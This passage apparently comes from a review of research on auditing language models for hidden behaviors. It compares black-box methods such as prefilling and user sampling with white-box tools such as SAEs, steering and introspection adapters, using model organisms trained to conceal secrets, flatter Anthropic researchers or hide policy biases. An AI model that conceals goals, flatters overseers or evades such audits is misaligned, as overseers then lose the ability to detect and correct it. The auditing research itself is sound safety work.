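Internal evidence sometimes led to the answer. One model is skeptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. In the version trained on documents and then with SFT, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 investigations with ordinary chat and in 8 with SAEs, where features about regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. Another model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. White-box tools did not help the auditor find this. With scaffolded user sampling, the auditor found it in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the model wrote user messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic.

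### Eliciting secrets

Prefilling also did well in an earlier test with narrower secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, a second to follow an instruction encoded in its prompt, and a third to assume the user's gender. All three learned not to reveal this information. A smaller model, acting as auditor, read one exchange along with a tool's output and tried to guess the secret.

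When the prompt asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also did better than reading the exchange alone, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not represent the secret then. On ordinary requests, where the secret affects the answer, the internal tools helped in most settings. The same tools usually gave no benefit on the original models, so the signal came from the training.

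The secret word was hard to elicit by any method, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

### Which closed models allow prefilling

Papers call prefilling and user sampling black-box methods because they use no activations, but both still need an interface that permits them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling to developers. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from the AI agent software company Agno, Claude models from version 4.6 onward don't support prefilling. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of these models.

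Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its API, still explains how to prefill older models. Few of these remain. The page lists Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and gives January 22, 2027 as the retirement date for Opus 4.5. The one exception for newer models is that, after a refusal, a developer can sometimes have a second model continue the text the first had written, but this doesn't let an auditor choose the words.

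Anthropic's interface also doesn't support user sampling or raw text completion, since it takes a list of messages and returns the assistant's next one. Developers who rewrite earlier turns mid-conversation may face further restrictions, which Anthropic introduced to make it harder to train other models on Claude's output. OpenAI's interface doesn't let callers write the token sequence themselves either.

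An outside auditor of these models therefore can't use any of AuditBench's three best tools. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends replacing prefilling with system prompt instructions, but AuditBench's auditor already controlled the system prompt in the configuration that scored 35.5%. A provider could restore auditors' control of the chat format without exposing activations, gradients or weights.

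### A clinical audit by queries alone

Queries alone can be enough to audit a model that has few inputs and returns exact numbers. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. These were statistical models and small neural networks, not language models. The researchers then made 24 flawed copies, each with one planted error. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup by 1.0 in log-odds, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value.

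GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which had flaws. It could write code to run the model on any inputs, but it saw only the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). All three failures were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of the reversals.

A script written for the task, also limited to queries, found all 24 flaws. The people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, although its prompt named the three kinds of flaw.

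The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures were real features of the model that were too small to count, but the program couldn't find 15% of the reported problems at all. Even on the eight models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 audits reported at least one problem. In the flawed models, however, the audits almost always listed the planted flaw first.

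Liu and Yang compared query-only access with white-box access for two neural networks. GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula to approximate each network. The formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it had only queries, so the weights hardly improved its description of these networks. Because neither network had a planted flaw, the comparison doesn't test whether weights would help to find one.

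### Is the access weak, or are the tools?

These results could mean that internal access adds little to what queries already reveal, or that current tools make poor use of it. The clearest evidence of poor tools is honesty steering, which lowered the success rate in AuditBench by 13 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computes the honesty vector from different examples and accounts for how far the activations already point in that direction. On the models trained on documents, an auditor with this tool succeeded in about 83% to 91% of investigations, compared with 35% to 39% with the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. Since the access and the benchmark were the same, the original result mostly reflected a bad steering vector.

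Scaffolded text completion also exceeds 80% on models trained on documents, so this improvement doesn't show that steering beats the best black-box tool. The improvement also doesn't cover the models trained on conversations, where AuditBench's other tools did badly.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used access to the weights to improve a model's self-reports rather than to interpret its activations. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviors, then trained a single small set of added weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behavior when asked. Attaching the adapter to AuditBench's models gave the auditor a 59% success rate, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the other white-box tools. All three figures come from their own comparison, whose baselines differ from the AuditBench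 results above.

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues had less success searching for better tools. They had an AI agent try to improve on their methods for about 25 hours. After 78 versions, the agent predicted decisions only 1 to 2 points better than relevance patching and had found no new source of information. The weights determine every decision exactly, but for rules with four fields the best tool predicted only 61% of decisions. The weights therefore contain information that these tools didn't extract, so the small gain doesn't show that internal access has little more to offer.

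The results are therefore stronger evidence against the tools tested (SAEs, logit lenses and circuit tracers) than against internal access itself. A more capable auditor might also get more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between good evidence and correct guesses to narrow as auditors improve.

### How planting a property affects the audit

Both explanations rest on model organisms, and how researchers train them can favor either kind of tool. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in the activations that an ordinary model wouldn't have. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word and gender models without unrelated chat data, and white-box tools then did unrealistically well on the secret word. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated data. The adapter from Shenoy and colleagues may have a similar advantage, since it learns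 to describe what fine-tuning added to a known model. When the model they trained the adapter on already had a behavior, the rate of correct self-reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Behavior that a production model acquires over its whole training may be just as hard to elicit.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that 80 of Pando's models had become worse at ordinary chat. Retraining the same rules with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most, so Pando's poor result for it may partly reflect damaged models. This is only a correlation, and of the nine tools, it was clear only for the logit lens.

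The damage can affect black-box tools too. When Wang and colleagues asked one of the original models to explain a decision, it gave no reason, whereas the retrained version did. Pando treats the missing explanation as a deliberate condition of the experiment, but Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the model no longer resembles one a company would deploy.

More realistic training of the audited models doesn't consistently favor white-box or black-box audits. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions, and audited 163 of these models. All three white-box tools improved audits of the race bias, but steering made audits of the age bias worse. A lens that translates activations into words revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the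 gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability. The black-box audits succeeded mainly when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their KTO training data mistakenly had the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The affected models then invented user messages in ordinary conversations, which resembles what user sampling is designed to produce. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The AuditBench results given here are the corrected ones.

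All of these benchmarks also test for something that shows in the model's outputs, such as a decision rule, a habit or a secret that affects the answers. This gives black-box auditors a chance to succeed, but it leaves out the cases where internal access matters most, in which two models behave identically but compute their answers differently. The Bird Labs denials described earlier come closer to testing this, because a probe could distinguish lies from honest denials when the wording alone could not. A direct test would plant two different mechanisms that produce the same outputs and ask the auditor which one a model has, so that only internal tools could reveal the answer.
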